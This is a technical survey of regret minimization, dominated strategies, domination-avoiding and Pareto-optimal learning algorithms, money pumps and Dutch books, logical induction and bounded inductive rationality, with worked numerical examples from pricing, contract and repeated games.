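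Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization*, prove this in general. Let S be the set of available strategies, T the set of things the opponent (or nature) might do, and U the player's payoff. The maximum regret of a strategy s is

R_S(s) = max over t in T of [ max over s* in S of U(s*, t) − U(s, t) ].

Deleting the dominated strategies from S leaves this number unchanged for every s. The inner maximum is the most that any available strategy would have earned against t. If a dominated strategy attains that maximum, the strategy that dominates it does too, so the deletion doesn't change the maximum. Chiesa and colleagues also show that a player ends up with the same set of strategies whether they delete dominated strategies before or after minimizing regret.

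The result requires S and T to be compact and U to be continuous, so that the maxima exist. Chiesa and colleagues also count a strategy as dominated only if it is weakly dominated by a strategy that is not itself weakly dominated. This makes no difference when there are finitely many pure strategies. In an infinite set, however, each strategy might be weakly dominated by the next, and deleting all of them would leave nothing to compare with. If the player can use mixed strategies, the deletion must include dominated mixed strategies as well as pure ones.

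External regret behaves the same way. Middle is never the best single action in hindsight, so its presence doesn't change the regret of any record of play. But dominated actions can still change how a learning algorithm plays. Suppose the learner runs multiplicative weights with η = 0.1 and has 98 extra actions, each paying 0.001 less than Left in both rows. It starts out playing Left or a near-copy of it 99% of the time, and if the optimizer always plays Down, the probability of Right takes about 46 rounds to reach one half. With only Left and Right, the learner would play Right with probability one half from the first round.

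Deleting an action can change policy regret even when that action is strictly dominated. In the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a learner that always defects has policy regret 2T − 4. Cooperation is strictly dominated in each round, but deleting it removes the reference agent that always cooperates, and policy regret falls to 0. This doesn't contradict the theorem. If t is the opponent's whole strategy and s is the learner's, then always defecting doesn't dominate always cooperating, because tit-for-tat responds to them differently.

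Minimizing regret and being undominated are also different properties. Cadilhac, Pérez and van den Bogaard (2018), in *The Impatient May Use Limited Optimism to Minimize Regret*, study infinitely long games with discounted payoffs. They prove that a dominated strategy never has less regret than the strategy that dominates it. The two may have equal regret, though, because maximum regret depends only on the worst case and the strategies may differ only in other cases. Some regret-minimizing strategies are therefore dominated. Some undominated strategies also have more than the minimum regret.

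Cadilhac and colleagues describe a family of strategies that have both properties. The player first acts as if the environment will cooperate, then switches permanently to the safest strategy. If several strategies are equally safe, the player chooses the one with the best upside. The player switches when the gap between the best and worst case, discounted to the present, is no larger than the minimum regret of the game. For example, if the gap is 10 at every position, the minimum regret is 2 and the discount factor λ is 0.9, the player switches at step 16.

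### Dominated actions in no-regret play

A no-regret learner can keep playing strictly dominated actions. Suppose the learner in the Up/Down game has two more actions, Left-plus and Right-plus, which pay 0.1 more than Left and Right in both rows. The optimizer alternates between Up and Down, and the learner alternates between Left and Right in step with it, earning 1 in every round. Always playing Left-plus or always playing Right-plus would have averaged only 0.6 against the same moves, so the learner's external regret is negative even though every action it plays is strictly dominated.

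To make this a no-regret algorithm, the learner follows the schedule only while the optimizer does, and switches permanently to multiplicative weights if the optimizer deviates. But the learner's swap regret is 0.1 per round, because it could have replaced Left with Left-plus and Right with Right-plus.

*Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2022) cites a 2013 finding by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk that the outcomes compatible with no external regret can include highly non-rationalizable ones. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about opponents whose own actions are justified in the same way. In a two-player game, these are the actions that survive iterated elimination, which removes every strictly dominated action, then every action that has become strictly dominated as a result, and so on until none remain.

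Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, construct an example with two sellers. In its simplest version, production is free and every buyer buys from one of them. If the sellers charge p and q, the first seller's profit is

p · e^(−p) / (e^(−p) + e^(−q)).

Two sellers who charge the same price split the market equally, and a seller who charges 1 more than its rival keeps 27% of it. If any price is allowed, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 2, which earns each seller 1.

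Now suppose the sellers may charge any whole number from 1 to 100, and both charge 10 in ten rounds out of every eleven and 100 in the other. Each averages 9.09 per round. The best single price against the rival's moves is 95, which wins nearly the whole market when the rival charges 100 but averages only 8.58. Neither seller has any regret, so two no-regret algorithms could play this way forever.

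Yet 100 is strictly dominated. Against a rival who charges 100, a price of 99 earns 72 while 100 earns 50, and the advantage is proportionally larger against lower prices. Once 100 is eliminated, 98 dominates 99 in the same way, and this continues until 4 is eliminated. A price of 1 earns less than 2 against every rival price. Only 2 and 3 survive, so throughout the game the sellers charge prices that iterated elimination removes. Nisan and Zerah's construction works for any target price above the competitive one.

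### Domination-avoiding learners

Nisan and Zerah then ask what a learner has to do to rule this out. Write r_s(a) for what action a would have earned in round s. Action a is δ-empirically dominated by action b up to round t if a did at least as well as b in only a small share of the rounds so far:

(number of rounds s ≤ t with r_s(a) ≥ r_s(b)) ≤ δt.

With δ = 0.05, for example, an action is dominated after 1,000 rounds if the same alternative has beaten it in at least 950 of them.

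A learner is *domination-avoiding* if, for any opponent and any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that, in every long enough game, the learner plays, on average, a δ-empirically dominated action in at most a fraction ε of the rounds. The definition depends only on how often one action beat the other, not on the size of the payoffs.

Nisan and Zerah prove that if every player in a finite game is a domination-avoiding learner, the share of rounds in which any action removed by iterated elimination is played goes to zero. In the Up/Down game, for example, Up beats Down in every round, so the row player almost entirely stops playing Down. Left then beats Right in almost every round, so the column player almost entirely stops playing Right. Both players end up with a payoff of 1 per round.

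The theorem covers only elimination by pure actions. Middle, which yields 0.4, is dominated by a coin flip between Left and Right but not by either action alone. If the optimizer alternates between Up and Down, Middle does better than Left in half the rounds and better than Right in the other half, so a domination-avoiding learner may keep playing it.

In the pricing game, the theorem implies that sellers will set prices close to the competitive price. Nisan and Zerah show that if neighbouring prices are at most ε apart and the range includes the competitive price, then only prices within 2ε of the competitive price survive elimination. They prove this for any cost and any sensitivity to price, including in markets where buyers may buy nothing. Two domination-avoiding sellers with the whole-number prices above would therefore settle on 2 and 3.

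Many familiar algorithms are domination-avoiding:

- Fictitious play and every other mean-based learner (one that almost never plays an action whose past total is clearly behind). Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and unequal payoffs differ by at least 0.1. An action that loses to another in all but 4.5% of t rounds is then at least 0.05t behind, so a mean-based learner drops it. Without a minimum difference, the losses could be too small to matter.
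- Multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls over time. In a version that multiplies each round's payoffs by the rate then in force, early rounds count for more, so the learner may favour an action whose plain average is behind. That version isn't mean-based, but an action that has lost almost every round still ends up with little weight.
- Every no-swap-regret learner, because replacing an action that nearly always loses would have produced a clear gain.
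- Any learner that runs a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each of finitely many situations, such as each possible pair of prices in the last round.

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, isn't on the list. In 2020 Calvano and others found that Q-learning sellers usually settled on high prices, which earned them roughly 70% of the extra profit available from full collusion. Nisan and Zerah ran multiplicative weights and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for a million rounds in the same market, and both converged to the competitive price. The Q-learning sellers remembered the last round's prices, but the last item on the list shows that memory alone can't explain the difference. Nisan and Zerah attribute the difference to foresight. A Q-learning seller takes into account the profits it expects in later rounds, so it can learn that cutting its price now starts a price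 war.

### How long elimination takes

Nisan and Zerah's theorem describes the limit but doesn't give a rate of convergence. Wu and colleagues show that convergence can be very slow in games they call "diamond in the rough". Each player has K actions. For K = 3, the payoffs before rescaling are as follows, where c is a large penalty.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −c | 1, −c |
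| Row 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −c |
| Row 3 | −c, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

Row 2 beats row 1 in every column, so row 1 is eliminated. Column 2 then beats column 1, row 3 beats row 2, and column 3 beats column 2, with the losing action eliminated each time. Only the bottom-right cell remains, which is the best outcome for both players. With K actions per player, this takes 2K − 2 eliminations.

Learning is slow because each action looks very bad until the other player has moved on to a later one. Suppose c is 10 and both players use fictitious play, starting with action 1. The row player switches to row 2 after one round. In that round, column 2 would have earned 11 less than column 1, and it gains back only 1 per round, so the column player takes about 11 more rounds to switch. By then, row 3 would have earned −10 in each of 12 rounds where row 2 would have earned 2, so the row player takes another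 144 rounds to switch to row 3. The column player then takes another 1,860 rounds to switch to column 3. The players reach the best outcome after about 2,000 rounds with three actions, and after about 390,000 with four.

Each switch takes a fixed multiple of the time already elapsed, so the total time grows exponentially with the number of actions. Wu and colleagues prove this for dual averaging, a family that includes fictitious play and multiplicative weights, when the learning rate never increases. If K is at least 3 and c at least 3K², then with probability at least 1/4 one of the players puts no weight on its equilibrium action for the first 3^(K−2) rounds. (Multiplicative weights never drops an action entirely, so for that algorithm "no weight" can only mean negligible weight.) For 20 actions, that is 387 million rounds. The players see the full payoffs of all their actions, so the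 delay isn't due to poor information.

This inertia also lets an optimizer profit from a mean-based learner, but here it delays both players even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

A guarantee of low swap regret doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the row player still plays row 1 occasionally while the column player plays column 1. Moving to column 2 would sometimes reduce the column player's payoff by 1 + c, which is enough to justify staying on column 1 even if the row player chooses row 2 about c times as often as row 1. The column player's use of column 1 then justifies row 2. Each action in this sequence can be played at least c times as often as the one before it, and only the first, row 1, involves any regret.

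Wu and colleagues consider a game with ten actions and c = 10. After 10¹³ rounds, the fastest-converging swap-regret algorithm they know of guarantees swap regret of about a billionth per round. An algorithm with swap regret that low can still never play the best outcome and earn at most half of that outcome's payoff. In their simulations, no-swap-regret algorithms were still stuck on the first few actions after 10⁸ rounds.

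Their remedy, Exp3-DH, forgets. (The letters DH stand for "diminishing history".) It is a variant of the bandit algorithm EXP3, so each player sees only the payoff of the action it took, possibly with noise. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner chooses an action with exponential weights on its scores, except for a small and shrinking probability of picking one uniformly at random.
2. It divides the payoff it receives by the probability with which it chose that action, which makes the estimate right on average for every action.
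3. It multiplies all old scores by (t/(t + 1))^β and then adds the new estimate.

In round t, a payoff from round τ has weight (τ/t)^β. With β = 10, a payoff from round t/2 counts about a thousandth as much as a current one, so a bad early record soon stops mattering.

Let Δ be the smallest payoff advantage that any step of the elimination relies on. In Wu and colleagues' bound, each further elimination multiplies the elapsed time by about (1 + 8/Δ)^(1/(1+β)). In the ten-action game with c = 10, Δ is 0.1 after rescaling and there are 18 eliminations. With β = 18, the factor is 1.26, and the last elimination takes about 51 times as long as the first. If the learner forgot nothing (β = 0), the factor would be 81 and the ratio would exceed 10³². The bound is polynomial in the size of the game when β is set near the number of eliminations. It applies to the players' actions in the final rounds,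 not only to their average play.

The guarantee requires every player to run Exp3-DH. The algorithm gives older payoffs less weight and always adds the latest one to its scores at full weight, whereas the usual regret bounds need a learning rate that shrinks as the game gets longer. Those bounds therefore don't protect an Exp3-DH player against an optimizer.

### Why avoiding dominated actions doesn't prevent exploitation

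Fictitious play is domination-avoiding, but it loses every round of matching pennies to an optimizer who can predict it. Neither heads nor tails is dominated, so requiring the learner to avoid dominated actions does not restrict it in this game.

A mean-based learner is a fairer test because it can also be no-regret. In the three-action game, the optimizer made its profit by playing Bottom while such a learner played Right, although Mid would have been better for the learner in each of those rounds. But Right had beaten Mid throughout the first half, when the optimizer played Top. Even at the end of the game, Right had therefore beaten Mid in half of all rounds, far from the level at which a domination-avoiding learner must stop playing Right. An optimizer can always keep this rule from excluding a bad action in the same way, if the action was good against something the optimizer played earlier.

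The theorem on iterated elimination doesn't help either, because it assumes that all players avoid dominated actions, which the optimizer doesn't have to do. In the Up/Down game, an optimizer who keeps playing the dominated action Down 51% of the time stops the elimination at its first step. The learner then has good reason to keep playing Right, and the optimizer earns 2.49 per round instead of 1.

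Avoiding dominated actions can reduce a learner's earnings. The sellers who alternate between 10 and 100 earn 9.09 each, while domination-avoiding sellers earn at most about 1.5 when they charge the same price. Against tit-for-tat, cooperation loses to defection in every round in the learner's own records, so any domination-avoiding learner ends up defecting almost always. It earns about 1 per round, while steady cooperation would earn 3. Nisan and Zerah regard this inability to accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain as the main limitation of the class.

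Domination avoidance only prevents a learner from continuing to play an action that a single alternative has beaten nearly the whole time. Domination-avoiding learners include both mean-based learners, which optimizers can manipulate, and no-swap-regret learners, which they can't, so an optimizer may or may not be able to manipulate a learner with this property.

### Dominated algorithms

Judging a learner one action at a time misses how its choices affect the optimizer's later play. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues apply the idea of dominance to whole algorithms instead. The learner knows its own payoffs but not the optimizer's, and it commits to an algorithm A. Let V_L(A, u_O) be the learner's long-run payoff per round when an optimizer with payoffs u_O plays its best sequence of moves against A. Algorithm A′ *Pareto-dominates* A if

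V_L(A′, u_O) ≥ V_L(A, u_O) for every u_O,

and the inequality is strict for a set of optimizer payoffs with positive measure. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if nothing dominates it.

In the Up/Down game, neither multiplicative weights nor the stubborn player who always chooses Left dominates the other. Against the usual optimizer, multiplicative weights earns about 0.5 and the stubborn player earns 1. Against a hostile optimizer, who tries only to lower the learner's payoff, multiplicative weights still earns 0.5 and the stubborn player earns 0.

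Multiplicative weights is nevertheless dominated in some games, and so is the whole family of follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms to which it belongs. These algorithms choose the mixed strategy y that maximizes

Σ_{s<t} u_L(x_s, y) − R(y)/η,

where R is a penalty that favours spreading probability over several actions. If R(y) is Σ y(b) ln y(b), the result is multiplicative weights.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example is the contract game with three levels of effort. The principal pays the agent either the full reward or nothing.

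| Effort | Agent's payoff if paid | Agent's payoff if not paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Full | 1/2 | −1/2 |

In this example, the free-fall contract pays with probability 2/3 in the first half of the game and never pays in the second. The agent's gains from full effort cancel its later losses from moderate effort, so its average payoff is 0. This equals its security value, since it could always make no effort. Replacing moderate effort with no effort would have gained it 1/12 per round, averaged over the whole game.

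An algorithm's asymptotic menu is the set of long-run average outcomes from which an optimizer can choose. Every outcome on a no-regret menu gives the learner at least its security value, so the learner gains nothing by offering a corner where it gets only that much. If the learner changes its algorithm to remove such a corner, optimizers who would have chosen it must choose another outcome. The learner does at least as well against all of these optimizers and better against some. All other optimizers choose as before.

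The learner can remove such a corner only if it isn't on the no-swap-regret menu, because every no-regret menu contains the no-swap-regret menu. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a no-regret algorithm whose menu has finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal exactly when the menu's worst outcomes for the learner are the same as those on the no-swap-regret menu. In the contract game, the free-fall outcome has positive swap regret, so it violates this condition. They also had to prove that the menus of follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms have finitely many corners in this game. The result still holds under small changes in the payoffs. They conjecture that the characterization also holds for menus with curved edges.

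No-swap-regret algorithms meet the condition trivially, so nothing dominates them. This holds against all rivals, including those with high regret. Any rival algorithm either offers the same menu or offers some outcome that the no-swap-regret menu lacks, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that some optimizer would then leave the learner worse off. (They assume that the learner has no weakly dominated action and that one cell of the payoff table is strictly its favourite. Almost all payoff tables meet both conditions.)

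### Why so many algorithms are undominated

The characterization can also be used to construct infinitely many other Pareto-optimal algorithms. Each extends a no-swap-regret algorithm by letting the optimizer request additional outcomes in which the learner has no regret and earns more than its security value. If the optimizer departs from the agreed schedule, the learner switches to the no-swap-regret algorithm.

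In the contract game where both sides gained from manipulation, the agent earned 0.20 per round. Its security value is 0 and its external regret in this outcome is also 0, so the agent can add the outcome to its menu. This principal will choose that outcome over any fixed contract. The resulting algorithm is Pareto-optimal, and this principal can manipulate it to the benefit of both. Similarly, the algorithm that dominates multiplicative weights often does not have the no-swap-regret property, because it has to keep the outcomes in which manipulation helps the learner and drop only the wasteful ones.

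Even an algorithm that learns nothing can be Pareto-optimal. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a learner is Pareto-optimal if it always plays its part of the cell that gives it the highest payoff. If Up and Left gave the Up/Down learner a payoff slightly above 1, the stubborn player would be Pareto-optimal, even though it gets zero against an opponent who always plays Down. An algorithm that did better against that opponent would have to answer Down with Right at least some of the time, which other optimizers would exploit. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out some popular algorithms but is far from guaranteeing safety.

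### The best algorithm for a known mix of opponents

To choose among undominated algorithms, the learner needs some idea of whom it will face. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* assumes that the learner knows its own payoffs and the probability of each of k possible optimizer types. The paper describes the Pareto-optimal algorithms as exactly those that are best against some distribution over these types.

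Suppose the learner in the original Up/Down game expects either the usual optimizer or the hostile one. It could play Right as long as the optimizer plays Down. If the optimizer ever plays anything else, the learner would play Left with probability 0.51 from then on.

| Learner's payoff per round | Usual optimizer | Hostile optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always Left | 1 | 0 |
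| Right while the optimizer plays Down, then 51% Left | 1 | 0.49 |

The usual optimizer gets 2 per round by accepting the offer and at most 1.98 otherwise. The hostile optimizer refuses the offer but can't reduce the learner's payoff below 0.49. No algorithm can guarantee the learner more than 1 against the usual type or 0.5 against the hostile type, so the offer is nearly optimal whatever the probabilities of the two types. However, the learner must know that these are the only possible types. Against a third type who profits only from Up and Left, the offer earns the learner 0.51, while multiplicative weights earns 1.

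The offer isn't no-regret, since an opponent could play Up once and then Down forever. The paper also shows how to find the learner's best no-regret algorithm in polynomial time. The calculation assigns one long-run outcome to each type. Each outcome must have no regret, and each type must like its own outcome at least as much as those of the other types and anything on the no-swap-regret menu. These constraints are linear. The no-swap-regret algorithm again serves as the fallback. The corresponding single-round problem, in which a leader commits to a mixed strategy against several types of follower, is NP-hard.

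Without the no-regret requirement, the paper's method gets within ε of the best expected payoff, but its running time is exponential in the smaller of the number of types and the size of the game. One of its steps, deciding whether any learning algorithm can hold each type to a given payoff, is NP-hard. A learner that cares only about the worst type can avoid this difficulty. It starts with an overly ambitious menu and switches to a less ambitious one whenever it finds that it can't enforce the current one. This gives it nearly the best possible guarantee without computing what that guarantee is.

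### When every policy is undominated

The set of possible opponents determines whether Pareto-optimality rules out any policies. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that if an agent might face any computable environment, every policy is Pareto-optimal, including one that acts at random or never reacts to anything.

For any environment where policy B earns more than policy A, their argument constructs a second environment where A earns more. The two policies must at some point respond differently to the same history. The second environment is identical to the first up to that point, but afterwards gives the highest reward forever to an agent that does what A would do and nothing to any other. B therefore doesn't dominate A. If the policies are random, the second environment rewards an action that A is more likely to take than B is.

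The optimizers that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider can't play this role. Each maximizes its own payoff in a fixed game, so it won't reward the learner for an arbitrary choice in round 17 unless it gains by doing so. A fixed payoff table also limits the rewards that any opponent could give. In the Up/Down game, an agent that always played Middle would earn 0.4 per round, while one that always tossed a coin between Left and Right would average 0.5, whatever strategy the opponent used.

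## Unexploitability as the absence of a winning betting strategy

Under an older test, an agent is exploitable if someone could offer it a series of bets or trades, each of which it would accept, that together leave it worse off whatever happens. This test requires neither a learning rule nor a repeated game.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to the agent who accepts them. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain, and will pay up to those amounts for bets that return 1 if they win. A bookmaker who sells it both bets collects 1.10 and pays out 1, so the agent loses 0.10 whether or not it rains.

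A money pump exploits an agent through a series of trades. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent ends up with an apple again but has lost three pence, and it would presumably make the same trades again.

### The argument for maximizing expected utility

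An agent maximizes expected utility if it gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, weights those numbers by how likely each choice makes each outcome, and picks the choice with the highest total. Philosophers and economists have long used Dutch books and money pumps to argue that a rational agent decides this way. Bales examines a version of the argument about future AI systems that are at least as capable as people. It starts from four conditions on an agent's preferences over prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes:

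- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, the agent would give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A were high enough, but not if it were low enough.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, as long as the agent gets the same thing otherwise.

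A mathematical theorem shows that an agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it maximized expected utility. The argument adds three premises, all of which Bales rejects: that anyone who violates one of the conditions will accept some series of trades that ends in a sure loss, that highly capable AI systems won't be exploitable in this way, and that knowing these systems maximize expected utility would help people predict what they will do.

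The fruit trader shows how violating transitivity can lead to a sure loss. There is a similar argument for completeness, since an agent that can't rank A against B might swap A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A. Bales suspects this argument works but notes that Elliott Thornley disputes it. Nobody has found such an argument for continuity. Suppose an agent refuses to risk some terrible outcome at any odds. It will pay a penny to avoid any chance of that outcome, whether 10% or 0.01%. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower chance of the outcome in return, so it doesn't face a sure loss.

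Bales also doubts that developers would make AI systems fully immune to money pumps. A weakness does no harm if nobody can exploit it. Company boards, for example, face fierce competition, yet they decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the fruit trader's. Making preferences consistent also takes effort and computing power that could go into other abilities, such as understanding financial markets. And people mostly exploit each other with threats, lies or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. He concludes that the pressure to be competent may push AI systems toward maximizing expected utility without taking them all the way.

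As for prediction, any behavior maximizes some utility function. The fruit trader may have wanted a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple, in which case it got what it wanted for three pence. This objection also affects the definition of exploitation. The three pence are a loss only if the last apple is worth no more to the trader than the first, so even identifying a money pump requires a benchmark.

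Consistent preferences also don't protect a learner in a repeated game. Suppose the learner in matching pennies believes that the optimizer is tossing a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, and updates this belief by the laws of probability. Its best choice under this belief is always the side that has come up more often, so it plays exactly like fictitious play and can lose every round. It maximizes expected utility throughout, but it loses because its beliefs about the optimizer are wrong, which a Dutch book doesn't test for.

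### Beliefs that are still developing

In another respect, the Dutch book test is too strict. An agent passes only if its beliefs obey the laws of probability, which require it to be certain of every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent must be at least as sure of it as of that equation. If the agent prices a bet on the claim at 0.10, anyone who has computed the digit can make a sure profit. No agent with limited computing power can prevent such losses for every claim.

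"Logical Induction" treats an agent's changing beliefs as prices in a market. Each day, the market lists a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process keeps adding to a list of proven sentences. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the current prices, based on all the prices so far.

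Since most sentences are still unproven, a trader's holdings have no single known value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them in every world that is plausible on day n, meaning every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the sentences proven by then. (Consistency here only covers the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check.) The trader's plausible net worths are

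{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n },

where T_i is the trade on day i, including the cash paid or received, and W(…) is its value in world W. A trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below but not above. In other words, it risks only a fixed amount and its possible gains have no limit. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can produce its strategy for day n in a time polynomial in n.

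For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever and a trader buys one share each day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader never risks more than 0.50t and gains 0.50 a day from then on, so it exploits the market.

Traders can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never proves. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one such sentence at 0.20 each and ten in another at 0.30 each, for a total of 5. If the deductive process then proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world. A trader who can keep doing this exploits the market.

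Because of the lower bound, a trader that only gambles doesn't count as exploiting the market. For example, a trader that buys a share in an undecidable sentence every day at 0.50 might be n/2 ahead or n/2 behind after n days, so it doesn't exploit the market. But if the price starts at 0.50 and halves every day, the trader spends less than 1 in total, and its shares after n days are worth n if the sentence is true. This counts as exploitation even though the trader may never collect anything. The price of an undecidable sentence therefore can't fall to zero in a market that meets the criterion.

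Traders must also respond continuously to prices. Otherwise, no market could handle a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 0.50. A trader could buy at any price below 0.50, sell at any other price, and win every time. If a continuous strategy buys at some prices and sells at others, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Continuity helps the market roughly as randomizing helps a learner in matching pennies, since the opponent can't react sharply to an exact choice.

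Garrabrant and colleagues use this to construct a logical inductor, a market that meets the criterion. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. They prove that a logical inductor's prices converge and that the limits obey the laws of probability. Also, if a program can quickly write down an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long its proof takes. If these prices were repeatedly well below 1, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, and repeat, never risking more than 1.

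### Two sequences of prices

Suppose that each day a trader buys one share of a new sentence that the deductive process has already proven. If the price on day n is 1 − 1/n, the trader gains 1/n that day. If the price is 1 − 2^(−n), the trader gains 2^(−n).

| After day | Total gain at prices of 1 − 1/n | Average gain per day | Total gain at prices of 1 − 2^(−n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.29 | 0.999 |
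| 1,000 | 7.49 | 0.0075 | just under 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 0.000014 | just under 1 |

At prices of 1 − 1/n, the total grows roughly like the logarithm of n. It takes about six trillion days to reach 30, but it eventually passes every bound, so the trader exploits the market. At prices of 1 − 2^(−n), the total never reaches 1, so this trader doesn't exploit the market.

The second result depends on the limit of one share per day. Garrabrant and colleagues' definition has no such limit, so another trader could buy 2^n shares on day n, gain exactly 1 every day and exploit these prices too. This strategy is safe only because the sentences are already proven. If each proof arrived a day late, the trader would risk nearly 2^n overnight, and its plausible losses would be unbounded.

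Even without a limit on orders, the criterion allows any finite loss. A market could price every proven sentence at 0 for its first million days, then switch to the prices of a logical inductor. Any given trader can make only a finite profit in those million days, so the market still meets the criterion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory also gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

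The criterion also doesn't cover traders outside the permitted class. For example, some digits of π are so far out that no efficient method can predict them. A logical inductor learns to price the claim that such a digit is a 7 at about 0.10. A trader who could compute the digits would buy the true claims and sell the false ones, for an average profit of 0.18 per share. By waiting for each proof before betting again, it could make unlimited gains at limited risk. The market still satisfies the criterion because this trader isn't efficiently computable.

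Traders in the class can also do very well for a while. For any number N, some efficiently computable trader has the first N answers written into its program. It wins about 0.18N on those digits and then stops betting, so its winnings are bounded and it doesn't exploit the market. The criterion sets no common bound on the winnings of all traders, so it has the same weakness as a test that considers opponents one at a time.

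### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't decide what to do. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the idea to an agent that chooses. In each round t, the agent picks one option from a finite set and gives an estimate e_t, between 0 and 1, of the reward it will get. It then sees only that option's reward, r_t.

The theory compares the agent with a class of hypotheses, such as all strategies that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a predicted reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call the predicted reward the hypothesis's promise. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions.

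The *no-overestimation* condition requires that the agent's estimates not exceed its rewards on average in the long run:

limsup over T of (1/T) Σ_t (e_t − r_t) ≤ 0.

The *coverage* condition applies to any hypothesis whose promise exceeds the agent's estimate infinitely often. The agent must test such a hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over those tests, of r_t minus the promise. This record must go to minus infinity along the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

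Neither condition restricts the agent's choices by itself, but the two together do. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and an agent that always estimates 1 leaves no hypothesis that can promise more. Suppose that in each round the agent can take 0.5 for certain or open a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's program takes the sure payment, and nothing if the program opens the box. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises 0.5. This promise is always correct, so no test can count against the hypothesis, and the agent's estimate must be at least 0.5 in all but finitely many rounds. By the no-overestimation condition, the agent must then earn at least 0.5 on average, which it can do only by taking the sure payment almost all the time.

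This agent does badly by the standard of external regret, since the box would have paid 1 in nearly every round. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this conclusion by not assigning rewards to options the agent didn't take.

They prove more generally that if some option always guarantees at least L_t, and the agent can efficiently identify both the option and L_t, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L_t. They interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money, because an agent that can decline a scheme and keep L_t gets at least that much on average.

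A program can produce such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its current wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, for example 1/(t·i²) for hypothesis number i in round t.

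Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without bound, so a hypothesis whose predictions stay above the agent's estimate will always eventually have enough for another test. But the combined allowance of all hypotheses grows only like the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. This limits the agent's total overestimation to at most 24 after a million rounds.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, some hypothesis could compute each of the agent's choices in advance, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, so the agent would never test it.

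### Results for games

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider two such agents playing each other. They prove that, for any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than they could guarantee with a pure action, some pair of these agents has long-run play that comes arbitrarily close to it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting. Two of these agents can therefore cooperate in nearly every round and earn almost 3 each, while two no-regret learners end up defecting.

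The agents in the proof keep cooperating because they test other hypotheses only in unrepresentative rounds. Suppose both estimate a payoff of 2 and cooperate in almost every round. In a few special rounds, one player tests other hypotheses while its partner makes the most damaging reply. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 4 then earns only 1, so its record falls by 3 with each test. Defecting in an ordinary round would have earned 5, but the agent never tests the hypothesis there. (The theory rescales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect this example.) The result shows that some pairs of agents can cooperate, but not that most will. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of play converge to Nash or correlated equilibria.

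In the other direction, they prove that each agent earns at least its pure-action guarantee in the long run. In some games this guarantee is low. In matching pennies, for example, it is −1, the worst possible payoff. An agent that runs the auction without random numbers may lose every round to an optimizer who predicts it. Hypotheses that predict a win fail their tests, and the agent's estimates fall toward −1 on average, so it still meets both conditions. A no-regret learner would lose almost nothing per round.

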